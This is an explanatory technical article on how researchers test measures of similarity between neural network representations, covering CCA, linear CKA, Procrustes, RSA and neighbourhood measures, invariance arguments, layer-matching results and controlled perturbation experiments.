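# How to test measures of similarity between neural network representations

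## What similarity measures compute and what a test of them needs

An artificial neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit turns the numbers it receives from the previous layer into one number, its activation. To study what happens between input and output, researchers feed a network a fixed set of inputs, say a few thousand photographs or sentences, and record the activations of one layer. The layer's *representation* of those inputs is the matrix of these activations, with one row per input and one column per unit. A *similarity measure* takes two representations of the same inputs and returns one number that describes how alike they are.

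*Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of comparison methods at over 100. Popular measures often give conflicting results for the same pair of networks, and their formulas don't show which result to trust. Researchers therefore test the measures on pairs of representations whose similarity they know, or can at least defend, and check whether each measure's results match.

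### Why the units of two networks do not line up

Each row in one representation matrix belongs to the same photograph as that row in the other, but the columns do not correspond. One layer may have 512 units and the other 768. Even when the widths are equal, the order of units is arbitrary, because swapping two units together with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) concludes that the two systems have no shared coordinate system and so cannot be correlated directly.

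Reordering units is only the mildest change to a representation that the next layer's weights can compensate for. Write $X$ for the representation and suppose the next layer multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) points out that one can multiply $X$ by any invertible matrix $A$ and $W$ by $A^{-1}$ without changing the product: $XA \cdot A^{-1}W = XW$. Every number in the representation may change while the next layer's output stays the same. Information held in a single unit of one network may therefore be spread over hundreds of units in another.

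For example, suppose a layer with two units responds to three inputs with the activations $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and a second network responds with the same points rotated by 90 degrees: $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(1,-1)$. The distances between inputs are the same in both networks, but the correlation between the two first units is $-0.5$, and between the two second units $+0.5$. Anyone comparing the networks unit by unit would conclude that they have little in common.

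A comparison therefore has to go through the inputs, the one thing the two matrices share. Measures can compare how the inputs are arranged relative to one another in each network, or fit a transformation of the columns that brings one matrix close to the other. The result is a single number because the questions require ranking pairs of representations, for example to decide whether layer 5 of one network is more like layer 5 or layer 6 of another. However, a single number discards most of what the matrices contain, and different measures discard different things.

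### The formulas

$X$ is an $n \times p_1$ matrix and $Y$ is an $n \times p_2$ matrix, with $p_1 \le p_2$. Row $i$ of $X$, written $x_i$, corresponds to one input, and column $j$, written $x^{(j)}$, corresponds to one unit. Except where noted, both matrices are centred, meaning that each unit's average over the inputs is zero. $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values.

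Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the units in $X$ and a weighted sum of the units in $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then looks for the next such pair, uncorrelated with the pairs it already has, and so on:

$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\,v_i} \operatorname{corr}(Xw_i,\, Yv_i), \qquad \text{CCA}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i=1}^{p_1}\rho_i .$$

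Some researchers average the squares $\rho_i^2$ instead. The idea is that two layers are alike if every direction in the smaller one has a well-correlated partner in the other, however faint the direction is. Two variants try to limit the influence of faint directions, which may be noise. SVCCA (singular vector CCA) first reduces each matrix to its principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, keeping enough of them to explain usually 99 percent of the variance, and then runs CCA. PWCCA (projection-weighted CCA) keeps every direction but weights each correlation by how much the corresponding sum $h_i = Xw_i$ has to do with the original units:

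$$\text{PWCCA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j \left|\langle h_i, x^{(j)}\rangle\right| .$$

The weights come from $X$ alone, so exchanging the two networks can change the score.

Linear predictivity drops the search for paired directions and fits an ordinary linear regression of one representation on the other. Its score is the share of variance in $X$ that $Y$ can predict:

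$$R^2(X,Y) = 1 - \frac{\min_B \|X - YB\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2} .$$

The matrix $B$ is unconstrained, so this is the most permissive way of mapping one network onto another. It is also asymmetric, since a wide layer may predict a narrow one well but not the reverse. Wu and colleagues use the same fit but report the correlation between prediction and target instead of $R^2$.

The orthogonal Procrustes distance allows much less. It permits only rotations and reflections, which keep all distances and angles between inputs, and records how far apart the matrices remain after the best one:

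$$d_{\text{Proc}}(X,Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I}\|XQ - Y\|_F = \left(\|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\|X^\top Y\|_*\right)^{1/2}.$$

If the widths differ, one can pad the narrower matrix with columns of zeros. A smaller distance means greater similarity. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, scale both matrices to norm 1 and use the squared distance, which then lies between 0 and 2.

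Soft matching forbids rotation altogether and pairs individual units. With unequal widths a strict one-to-one pairing is impossible, so the measure treats the task as optimal transport, the problem of shipping goods from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Each unit of $X$ has a load of $1/p_1$ to distribute, each unit of $Y$ takes in $1/p_2$, and shipping between two units costs more the more their activations differ:

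$$d_{\text{soft}}(X,Y) = \sqrt{\min_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\|x^{(i)} - y^{(j)}\|^2}, \quad P_{ij}\ge 0,\ \ \sum_j P_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{p_1},\ \ \sum_i P_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{p_2}.$$

With both matrices scaled to norm 1, the Procrustes distance in the toy case above is 0, because the two networks differ only by a rotation. The soft matching distance is 1, the same as for two pairs of wholly uncorrelated units. Both values are correct, because the Procrustes distance compares the shapes of the two clouds of points, while the soft matching distance compares what single units respond to.

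The remaining measures never match columns at all. Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) computes, inside each network separately, the inner product between every two inputs. This gives two $n \times n$ matrices, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, and linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between them when one reads each as a long list of numbers:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle \operatorname{vec}(XX^\top), \operatorname{vec}(YY^\top)\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

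The score runs from 0 to 1. It is high for two layers if pairs of inputs with large inner products in one layer also have large inner products in the other.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is the older relative, and comes from neuroscience. It tabulates a distance $d$ between every two inputs in each network and correlates the $n(n-1)/2$ distinct entries of the two tables, typically by rank (Spearman's $\rho_s$):

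$$\text{RSA}(X,Y) = \rho_s\big(\{d(x_i,x_j)\}_{i<j},\ \{d(y_i,y_j)\}_{i<j}\big).$$

Ranks suffice here because only the order of the distances has to agree. RSA can use different distances $d$. The classical choice is one minus the correlation between two rows, but *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan et al., 2025) recommends others for noisy brain data, including distances that take the noise into account. RSA is therefore a family of measures, and two papers that report "RSA" may have used different ones.

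Neighbourhood measures throw away still more. For each input $i$ they find the $k$ inputs nearest to it in each network, the sets $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and count the overlap:

$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{|N_X(i)\cup N_Y(i)|}, \qquad \text{mutual } k\text{-NN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

If an input has ten neighbours in each network and five in common, it adds $5/15$ to the Jaccard sum and $5/10$ to the mutual $k$-nearest-neighbour sum. The arrangement of far-away inputs doesn't affect either score.

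### What each measure ignores

A measure is *invariant* to a transformation if applying it to a representation leaves the score unchanged. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) tabulates the invariances of several dozen measures. The measures defined above have the following invariances.

| Measure | Reordering units | Rotation, reflection | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
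|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | yes | only if the same subspace survives the reduction |
| PWCCA | yes | only of $Y$ | yes | only of $Y$ |
| Linear predictivity | yes | yes | yes | only of the predictor $Y$ |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | yes | yes | only after normalisation | no |
| Soft matching | yes | no | yes | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | no |
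| RSA | yes | with Euclidean or cosine distance; not with correlation distance | yes | no |
| Jaccard, mutual $k$-NN | yes | yes | yes | no |

The table differs from the survey by Klabunde and colleagues on one point. The survey marks PWCCA as changing when units are reordered, but PWCCA's weights are sums over all units, so reordering the units does not change them.

The last column is contested. The argument with $A$ and $A^{-1}$ seems to favour measures that ignore every invertible map, but Kornblith and colleagues proved that such measures cannot tell representations apart once a layer is wide enough relative to the number of inputs.

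### What researchers do with the scores

Researchers often use similarity measures to diagnose problems in networks. Kornblith and colleagues built image classifiers in which they repeated the layers two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but at eight times the depth accuracy fell, and linear CKA showed that more than half of the network was very similar to its last layer. To check this, they trained a *probe* on each layer, a small classifier that receives only the frozen representation and so reveals what information it holds. The probes stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the later layers were adding nothing. They also found that networks trained on two different image collections have similar early layers.

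Others have tracked how a network's representations change during training, compared models trained with and without human labels, or checked how closely a small model's representations match those of the large model it learned from. Neuroscientists use RSA to compare brains across species and age groups, and to compare brain recordings with artificial networks, because it doesn't require a mapping between units and electrodes.

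Conclusions in that last field depend heavily on the similarity measure used. Wu and colleagues cite a large study in which convolutional networks, which scan an image with small local filters, matched brain activity about as well as transformers, which let every part of an image interact with every other. Architecture may make no difference to how brain-like a network is, or the measures may be too insensitive to detect a difference. To tell which, we need to know how the measures behave on networks that are known to differ.

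### A disagreement that the formulas cannot settle

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks of identical design on the same images, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. For each layer of one network, they then found the most similar layer in another. The most similar layer was the one at the same depth in 99.3 percent of cases under linear CKA and in 11.1 percent under PWCCA. The two measures take the same matrices as input but match most layers to different counterparts.

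Part of the reason is visible in the algebra. Let $u_i$ be the principal components of $X$ (each as a pattern over the inputs, scaled to length 1) and $\lambda_i$ the variance along each, up to a constant factor. Let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the same for $Y$. Then CCA with squared correlations and linear CKA are built from the same overlaps:

$$\text{CCA}^2 = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i,j}\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2, \qquad \text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}} .$$

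Plain CCA weights every direction equally, while CKA weights directions in proportion to their variance in both networks. PWCCA takes its weights from only one network. The measures therefore differ in how much low-variance directions count.

This explains the disagreement but doesn't show which measure is right. The case for CKA rests on the assumption that layers at the same depth of two such networks do similar work, and evidence for that assumption has to come from somewhere other than the measures. Low-variance directions may carry information that the network uses, and a measure that ignores them could then rate two networks as similar when they are not.

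### Sensitivity, specificity and pairs with a known answer

Ding and colleagues apply the medical-testing terms sensitivity and specificity to similarity measures. A medical test's sensitivity is the share of ill people it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. A similarity measure has *sensitivity* if it responds to differences that matter, such as the loss of information a network needs for its task, and *specificity* if it does not respond to differences that do not matter, such as a change of random seed that leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

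A useful test includes both pairs of representations that differ and pairs that don't, because a formula could pass on either kind alone by returning the same result every time. It would never miss a difference if it always returned "very different", and it would never raise a false alarm if it always returned "identical".

A test of a similarity measure needs *ground-truth pairs*, which are pairs of representations or models whose similarity, or whose rank among other pairs, researchers know independently of the measure. Usually they know only the rank. Similarity scores have no natural unit, and 0.87 on linear CKA does not mean the same as 0.87 on RSA, so few tests can prescribe an exact score. Most instead require the measure to score one pair as more similar than another. Many then report the rank correlation between the measure's ordering of pairs and the correct ordering. It is 1 if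 the orderings are identical and $-1$ if one is the reverse of the other.

### Where a right answer can come from

No definitive test exists for whether two neural networks are similar in general. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, a benchmark for similarity measures, attribute this to the many respects in which models can differ: accuracy, robustness to altered inputs, a preference for texture or shape in images, and the data they learned from. If two networks reach the same accuracy through different internal circuits, someone choosing between them for a product may rightly call them equivalent, while someone trying to understand how they work may rightly disagree.

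The survey by Klabunde and colleagues notes that when two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step alone accounts for the difference. But networks with the same outputs may still have quite different representations. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) concludes that researchers should interpret each measure by the kind of structure it can recover, and not treat the measures as interchangeable. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) describes performance as very task-dependent, so it evaluates its new measure on two public benchmarks.

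What remains is to fix one respect at a time and find pairs for which the answer in that respect is clear. There is a trade-off in this. Mathematics and deliberate manipulation give answers that are close to certain, but often for pairs that no one would meet in practice. Separately trained networks are what researchers actually want to compare, and with those the "right" answer always leans on an assumption, for example that networks trained in different ways really did end up with different representations. Researchers have drawn right answers from:

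- proof, which fixes how a score must behave when someone transforms the units of a layer;
- deliberate alteration, as when Ding and colleagues delete principal components from a representation and know how many are gone;
- statistical independence, which Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, produce by shuffling the rows of one matrix, so that any similarity left over is due to chance;
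- behaviour, on the reasoning that networks or layers that perform differently should also score as different;
- training conditions, where ReSi expects networks that learned from correct labels to resemble one another more than networks that learned from random ones;
- architecture, where the measure has to recognise which design produced a representation, as in *System identification of neural systems* (2023) and the work of Wu and colleagues;
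- internal organisation, which Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, change on purpose while holding accuracy nearly constant;
- a fact outside the models, such as the acoustic distances between vowels that Khaous and Wisniewski compute from recordings of speech.

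## What a measure should ignore: invariance and the layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues argued that a similarity measure should ignore rotation, reflection and uniform scaling, but should not ignore every invertible linear map. Linear CKA meets this standard, while CCA ignores all invertible linear maps. They supported this view with a theorem about wide layers, an argument about how networks learn, and a test on trained networks.

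### The theorem

Suppose a measure $s$ is invariant to every invertible linear map of its first argument, so that $s(XA, Z) = s(X, Z)$ for any invertible $p \times p$ matrix $A$. Let $X$ and $Y$ be $n \times p$ matrices of rank $n$, which requires at least as many units as inputs. Then $s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z)$ for every $Z$.

The proof constructs a map that turns $X$ into $Y$. The $n$ rows of $X$ are linearly independent, so we can add $p-n$ further rows to get a square invertible matrix $X'$, and extend $Y$ to $Y'$ in the same way. The matrix $A = X'^{-1}Y'$ is invertible and satisfies $X'A = Y'$. The first $n$ rows of this equation are $XA = Y$, so $s(Y,Z) = s(XA,Z) = s(X,Z)$.

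If the layers are wide enough, a trained network, an untrained one and a table of random numbers all get the same score against any third representation. Centring lowers the required width from $n$ to $n-1$, because the rows of a centred matrix sum to zero and so at most $n-1$ of them can be linearly independent. For example, the responses of two units to three inputs form a triangle in the plane. A linear map can turn any centred triangle into any other, so CCA gives every pair a perfect score of 1 unless one of the triangles collapses to a line.

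Wide layers are common. Some convolutional networks have more units in a layer than images in their training set, so using CCA on them would require more images than the network was trained on.

### Why scale might matter

With enough inputs the theorem no longer applies, so it can't show on its own whether a measure should ignore every invertible map. Kornblith and colleagues point out that such maps affect training, even though the next layer's weights can undo them in a finished network, which was the argument for ignoring them. In a linear network, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so if training stops early, the result depends on the scale of each direction. Stretching one direction tenfold therefore changes what the next layer learns.

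They also found that networks trained from different seeds have similar large principal components. Distances between inputs depend mostly on those components and are useful in practice, for example for transferring the style of one picture to another. A measure that ignores every invertible map gives the same score whether two networks agree only in their large components or only in their small ones.

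A measure can safely ignore rotation, which preserves all distances between inputs. If the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, training on rotated activations also gives the same distribution of outcomes. Uniform scaling is safe to ignore too, but a measure that ignores rotation should not also ignore separate rescaling of each unit. Any invertible matrix is a rotation or reflection, followed by a separate stretch of each axis, followed by another rotation or reflection. A measure that ignored both rotations and separate stretches would therefore ignore every invertible linear transformation, which is the case the theorem covers.

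Designers of new measures still work from this list. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proves that its measures don't change under rotation or uniform scaling, and shows with a counterexample that they can change under uneven stretching. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) subtracts a confounding term from each network's table of similarities and proves that this preserves invariance to rotation.

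Ignoring rotation also has a drawback. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment with Pythia language models in which researchers fitted a linear map from one representation to another, then added a random rotation to the map. On new data, $R^2$ fell to about $-0.96$, far worse than predicting the average every time. Linear CKA did not change, because its calculation does not involve the map. A high CKA score is therefore no evidence that a particular map between two networks is correct.

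### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues used layer matching as what they call a sanity check, and linear CKA matched nearly all layers across seeds while PWCCA matched few. They trained ten networks, each with ten layers, to classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They left out the last layer, which holds the class scores, and compared each remaining layer of one network with all nine of another. A match was correct if the layer at the same position had the highest similarity score, so guessing would succeed 11.1 percent of the time. For measures that depend on the order of the two networks, they added the scores from both orders.

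They ran the same test on ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German. Each encoder has 12 sublayers, which alternate between attention (mixing information across words) and a feed-forward network (processing each word separately). Each sublayer has four points where activations can be read out. With 12 sublayers to choose from, guessing would be right 8.3 percent of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct matches.

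| Measure | Convolutional | Transformer: after normalisation | after scaling | after attention or feed-forward | after residual addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
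| PWCCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear predictivity | 45.4 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 | – | – | – | – |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA, width 0.2 | 80.6 | 76.5 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| RBF CKA, width 0.4 | 99.1 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| RBF CKA, width 0.8 | 99.3 | 80.8 | 95.8 | 93.6 | 90.0 |

RBF CKA replaces the inner product between two inputs with a number that decreases with the distance between them. The width, set as a fraction of the median distance, controls how fast it decreases. Linear HSIC (the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion) is linear CKA without the normalisation, up to a constant. It is sensitive to uniform scaling, so layers with large activations get large scores. Normalising it raises the success rate from 22.2 to 99.3 percent, which is good evidence that a measure should ignore overall scale.

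People usually cite the convolutional column in support of CKA. In that column, PWCCA does no better than chance, and CCA with mean correlation does much worse, so it must systematically rate wrong layers as more similar than the right one. But on the Transformers, every measure does far better than chance, and PWCCA beats linear CKA at three of the four points. A likely reason for the difference is the number of inputs relative to the number of units. The encoders processed 75,804 words and word fragments, many more than a layer has units, whereas the first convolutional layers have 16,384 units (16 filters at 32 × 32 positions) for 50,000 images.

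Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026) reran the test in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, and their results fit that explanation. They used ten small convolutional networks with eight layers each, and only 1,024 images. Linear CKA found the right layer in 94.4 percent of cases and Procrustes in 66.0 percent. CCA found it in exactly 12.5 percent, with no variation, which is the rate for guessing among eight layers. If their networks follow the published dimensions of this design, every layer has at least 2,304 units, so the theorem applies and CCA can't distinguish the layers. Normalised Procrustes and linear CKA ignore the same transformations, so their invariances can't explain the 28-point gap between them.

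In the Transformer columns, each version of CCA has the same success rate before and after the step that rescales each unit, because CCA is invariant to such rescaling. Linear CKA's success rate rises from 78.6 to 95.6 percent. After the rescaling, linear CKA also reveals a checkerboard pattern, in which attention sublayers resemble other attention sublayers and feed-forward sublayers resemble other feed-forward sublayers. The pattern recurs across seeds, and CCA cannot detect it.

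### What the test assumes and what a pass proves

The test assumes that layers at the same position do similar work, and some evidence for this doesn't depend on the measures under test. Ding and colleagues found that in BERT, a family of Transformer language models, probe accuracy depends strongly on a layer's depth and only weakly on the seed. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani matched up to 93.8 percent of layers by comparing which small changes to an image each layer responds to most, rather than by comparing activations.

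But "weakly" isn't "not at all". Where a seed does change what a layer can do, the test penalises a measure for noticing.

The assumption may fail altogether in very large networks. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) reports that very wide or deep networks often contain a long run of layers that are nearly identical under CKA, and that the layers in this block are highly dissimilar between seeds. A follow-up, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), reports that the block appears when a network is large relative to its training set. One principal component dominates the representation there, and the images that drive it share a background colour, which differs from seed to seed. CKA would do badly at matching these layers between seeds, but that may be because the layers really are different.

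The test only checks which layer is the best match, so passing it does not show whether a score of 0.8 is high or low. A measure can also pass for reasons that have little to do with learning. In a network whose layers all had different widths, a formula that only compared widths would get every match right. That formula would fail on the Transformers, whose layers are equally wide, but part of a successful match may still come from the architecture. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) finds that the first layer of a trained network can have a CKA of nearly 1 with the same layer before training.

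The layer-matching test is easier than it looks because it compares each layer only with layers of the other network. If a change of seed adds the same distance to every comparison, the ranking stays the same. Ding and colleagues also compared each layer with the other layers of its own network, using five pairs of 12-layer BERT models. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was closer to every other layer of its own model than to layer 7 of the other. Under CKA, layer 7 was closer to its counterpart in the other model than to layers 4 and 10 of its own. Procrustes fell between the two, and distinguished layers once they were four or five apart.

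Invariance and layer matching concern specificity. The same paper found that deleting components from BERT causes large losses of information that CKA misses, and layer matching does not reveal this failure.

### An example by hand

A small example shows how a measure can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. Let $X = U\,\mathrm{diag}(10, 1, 1)\,V^\top$ be a centred representation. The three columns of $U$ are patterns over the inputs, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The singular values 10, 1 and 1 are the strengths of these patterns. The variance of each pattern is proportional to the square of its singular value, so the first pattern accounts for 98 percent of the total.

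Let a second representation $Y$ have the same patterns with strengths $\tau_1, \tau_2, \tau_3$, and write $\sigma_i$ for the strengths in $X$. All the overlaps between different patterns are zero, and the formulas shrink to

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2\tau_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}\sqrt{\sum_i\tau_i^4}}, \qquad d_{\text{Proc}}^2 = 2 - \frac{2\sum_i\sigma_i\tau_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}\sqrt{\sum_i\tau_i^2}} .$$

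Now change $X$ in two ways: delete the third pattern, or keep all three patterns and swap the strengths of the first and third.

| Measure | Third pattern deleted: (10, 1, 0) | Strengths swapped: (1, 1, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (1 = identical) | 0.99995 | 0.02 |
| Squared Procrustes distance, normalised (0 = identical, 2 = maximum) | 0.0098 | 1.59 |
| CCA, mean correlation (1 = identical) | 0.67 | 1 |
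| Linear predictivity, $X$ from $Y$ (1 = perfect) | 0.99 | 1 |

For the deletion, CKA is $10001/\sqrt{10002 \cdot 10001}$. The strengths enter as fourth powers, so the strong pattern contributes 10,000 to the sum and each weak one contributes 1. Procrustes uses squares, so the ratio is only 100 to 1. As a share of each measure's range, the deletion changes Procrustes about a hundred times as much as CKA, though the Procrustes distance is still tiny. CCA weights every pattern equally. Two correlations are 1 and the third is 0, so the mean is 0.67. That mean includes the empty direction because the matrix still has three columns. Removing that direction and averaging over the other two would give 1.

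The swap has the opposite effect. CCA and linear predictivity give perfect scores because the swap divides the first pattern by ten and multiplies the third by ten, which is an invertible map. CKA falls to $201/10002$ because the pattern that dominates one representation is weak in the other.

Which scores are right depends on how the next layer uses the representation. If it uses the third pattern to tell cats from dogs, deleting the pattern destroys the network's ability to do so, and only CCA responds strongly. If the pattern is noise, CCA's strong response is misleading. After the swap, the next layer could produce exactly the same output as before if its weights were adjusted, but one trained from scratch would tend to learn the third pattern first.

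### Same function, different score

Two networks can differ by something close to such a swap while computing the same function. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, build an example from duplicated units. Take a network with two hidden units, whose centred responses over the inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong. Network A contains $M$ copies of the first unit and one copy of the second, and each copy passes on $1/M$ of the original outgoing weight. Network B contains one copy of the first unit and $M$ copies of the second. Their outputs are identical for every input, and an invertible linear map takes one hidden layer exactly to the other. But if $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the tables of inner products that the two units contribute, the layers have the tables $Mq_1 + q_2$ and $q_1 + Mq_2$, and so

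$$\text{CKA} = \frac{2M}{M^2+1} .$$

CKA is 0.8 with two copies and 0.2 with ten, and it tends to zero as $M$ grows. Copying a unit $M$ times multiplies the strength of its pattern by $\sqrt{M}$, so a hundred copies give the strengths (10, 1) in one network and (1, 10) in the other. Rescaling a unit has the same effect without any copies. Many networks use units that output zero when their total input is negative and otherwise pass it through unchanged. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten makes its pattern ten times stronger without changing the network's output.

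The example builds on *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026), which studies networks with one hidden layer. The paper proves that a broad class of weight changes that preserve the function can alter the hidden layer only by adding units whose effects on the output cancel, duplicating units, or rescaling them. The more spare units a network has, the wider the range of similarity scores it can get while computing the same function. For units of the kind just described, and with no more inputs than the input dimension plus one, the correlation with any reference table of similarities can come arbitrarily close to 1 or to $-1$. But the guarantee assumes nearly half a million extra units for 1,000 inputs.

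Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) reach a related result by a different argument in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*. Symmetries in the inputs can make many different representations equally good for a network's purpose, and these need not be rotations of one another. Ordinary training can make a representation drift among them, so its table of similarities changes over time.

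These results challenge the weakest point of the 2019 argument, the claim that scale carries meaning. A network can compute the same function with its features at different scales, so any meaning in scale must come from training. Theiss and colleagues give some theoretical support for this. They show that, under certain conditions, all the weights that compute a given function with the smallest possible sum of squares produce the same table of similarities, in which each feature counts according to its contribution to the output. Many training methods penalise large weights, but the work doesn't establish how close ordinary networks come to that minimum.

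Yamins and Nayebi propose instead to correct the measure, for example by counting each distinct feature once before computing CKA. They also prove that a linear CKA close to 1 guarantees a small Procrustes distance (after rescaling) and good linear predictivity, while a low CKA may only reflect how features are copied and scaled. The guarantee concerns variance, though, so it can hold even when a whole direction is missing, as in the deletion example.

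Kornblith and colleagues treat scale as part of what a network has learned, while Yamins and Nayebi treat much of it as an accident of implementation, but they don't disagree about the mathematics of CKA. A proof can establish which differences between two networks a measure ignores, but whether it should ignore them depends on which ones the researcher cares about.

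## Altering one representation by a known amount

To know exactly how two representations differ, researchers copy one and change the copy in a controlled way. They then compare the copy with the original. The similarity score should fall if and only if the change destroys information that the network needs, so researchers still need a way to decide whether a change matters. Ding and colleagues, for instance, delete principal components and judge the effect by the accuracy of probes.

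### Moving some of the points

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens to linear CKA when some inputs move and others don't. Take a centred representation $X$ of $n$ inputs, leave a subset $S$ of the inputs alone, and shift all the others by a distance $c$ in one direction $v$ (a vector of length 1). If $S$ makes up a fraction $\rho$ of the inputs, CKA between the original and the altered copy tends to a fixed value as $c$ grows:

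$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\text{CKA} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar x_S\|^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\|x_i\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{d}, \qquad d = \frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The first factor is the number of inputs that stayed divided by the number that moved. The second compares the squared distance from the origin of $\bar x_S$, the average of the inputs that stayed, with the average squared norm of all inputs. The third contains the effective dimension $d$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. The effective dimension equals the number of units if the variance is the same in all directions, and 1 if all the variance is along one direction. In trained networks it is usually far below the number of units.

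The limit should be low because the mean of a large set of points scattered around the origin is close to zero, unless the set forms a cluster of its own. Davari and colleagues expect a low limit partly because training methods that penalise large weights keep activations small. This is a weaker reason, because the second factor is a ratio and doesn't change when every activation shrinks.

In outline, the proof takes $c$ large enough that the shift is much larger than everything else in the altered copy. After centring, each row is roughly $c\,a_i v$, with $a_i = -(1-\rho)$ for inputs that stayed and $a_i = \rho$ for inputs that moved. The table of inner products is then roughly $c^2 aa^\top$, which, apart from the factor $c^2$, depends only on which inputs moved. CKA becomes $a^\top XX^\top a \,/\, (\|a\|^2\|XX^\top\|_F)$, and substituting the values of $a$ gives the formula. The direction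 $v$ does not appear in this expression, so it doesn't matter which way the points move.

When $S$ contains one input, that input becomes an outlier. After centring, moving all the other points one way is the same as moving that point the opposite way. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, the effective dimension is 16, and the point's squared norm equals the average. The factors are then $1/9{,}999$, 1 and 4, so CKA tends to about 0.0004, even though the other 9,999 points have not moved relative to one another.

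The point does have to move a long way. The table gives the scores for this example, calculated from the definitions, assuming the 16 directions have equal variance and the point moves at right angles to all of them. Distances are multiples of the typical norm.

| Measure | 50 times | 500 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (1 = identical) | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| Squared Procrustes distance, normalised (0 = identical, 2 = maximum) | 0.21 | 1.60 | 1.98 |
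| CCA; linear predictivity, original from copy (1 = perfect) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RSA with Euclidean distances and ranks | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| Mutual $k$-NN | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

Davari and colleagues suggest Procrustes as one of several measures to use alongside CKA, but it has the same weakness. The point just has to move farther before the weakness appears. RSA passes this test because it uses the ranks of distances, which limits the effect of one extreme distance. CCA and linear predictivity pass because a linear map can ignore the direction in which the point moved, but the same flexibility makes them useless on very wide layers.

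### Why the shift may not matter

This result counts against CKA only if the shift doesn't change the network's output. The next layer multiplies each row $x$ by its weights $W$, and $(x + cv)W = xW + c\,vW$. If $v$ is at right angles to the weights of every unit in the next layer, then $vW = 0$ and the output stays the same. Such directions always exist if the next layer has fewer units than this one.

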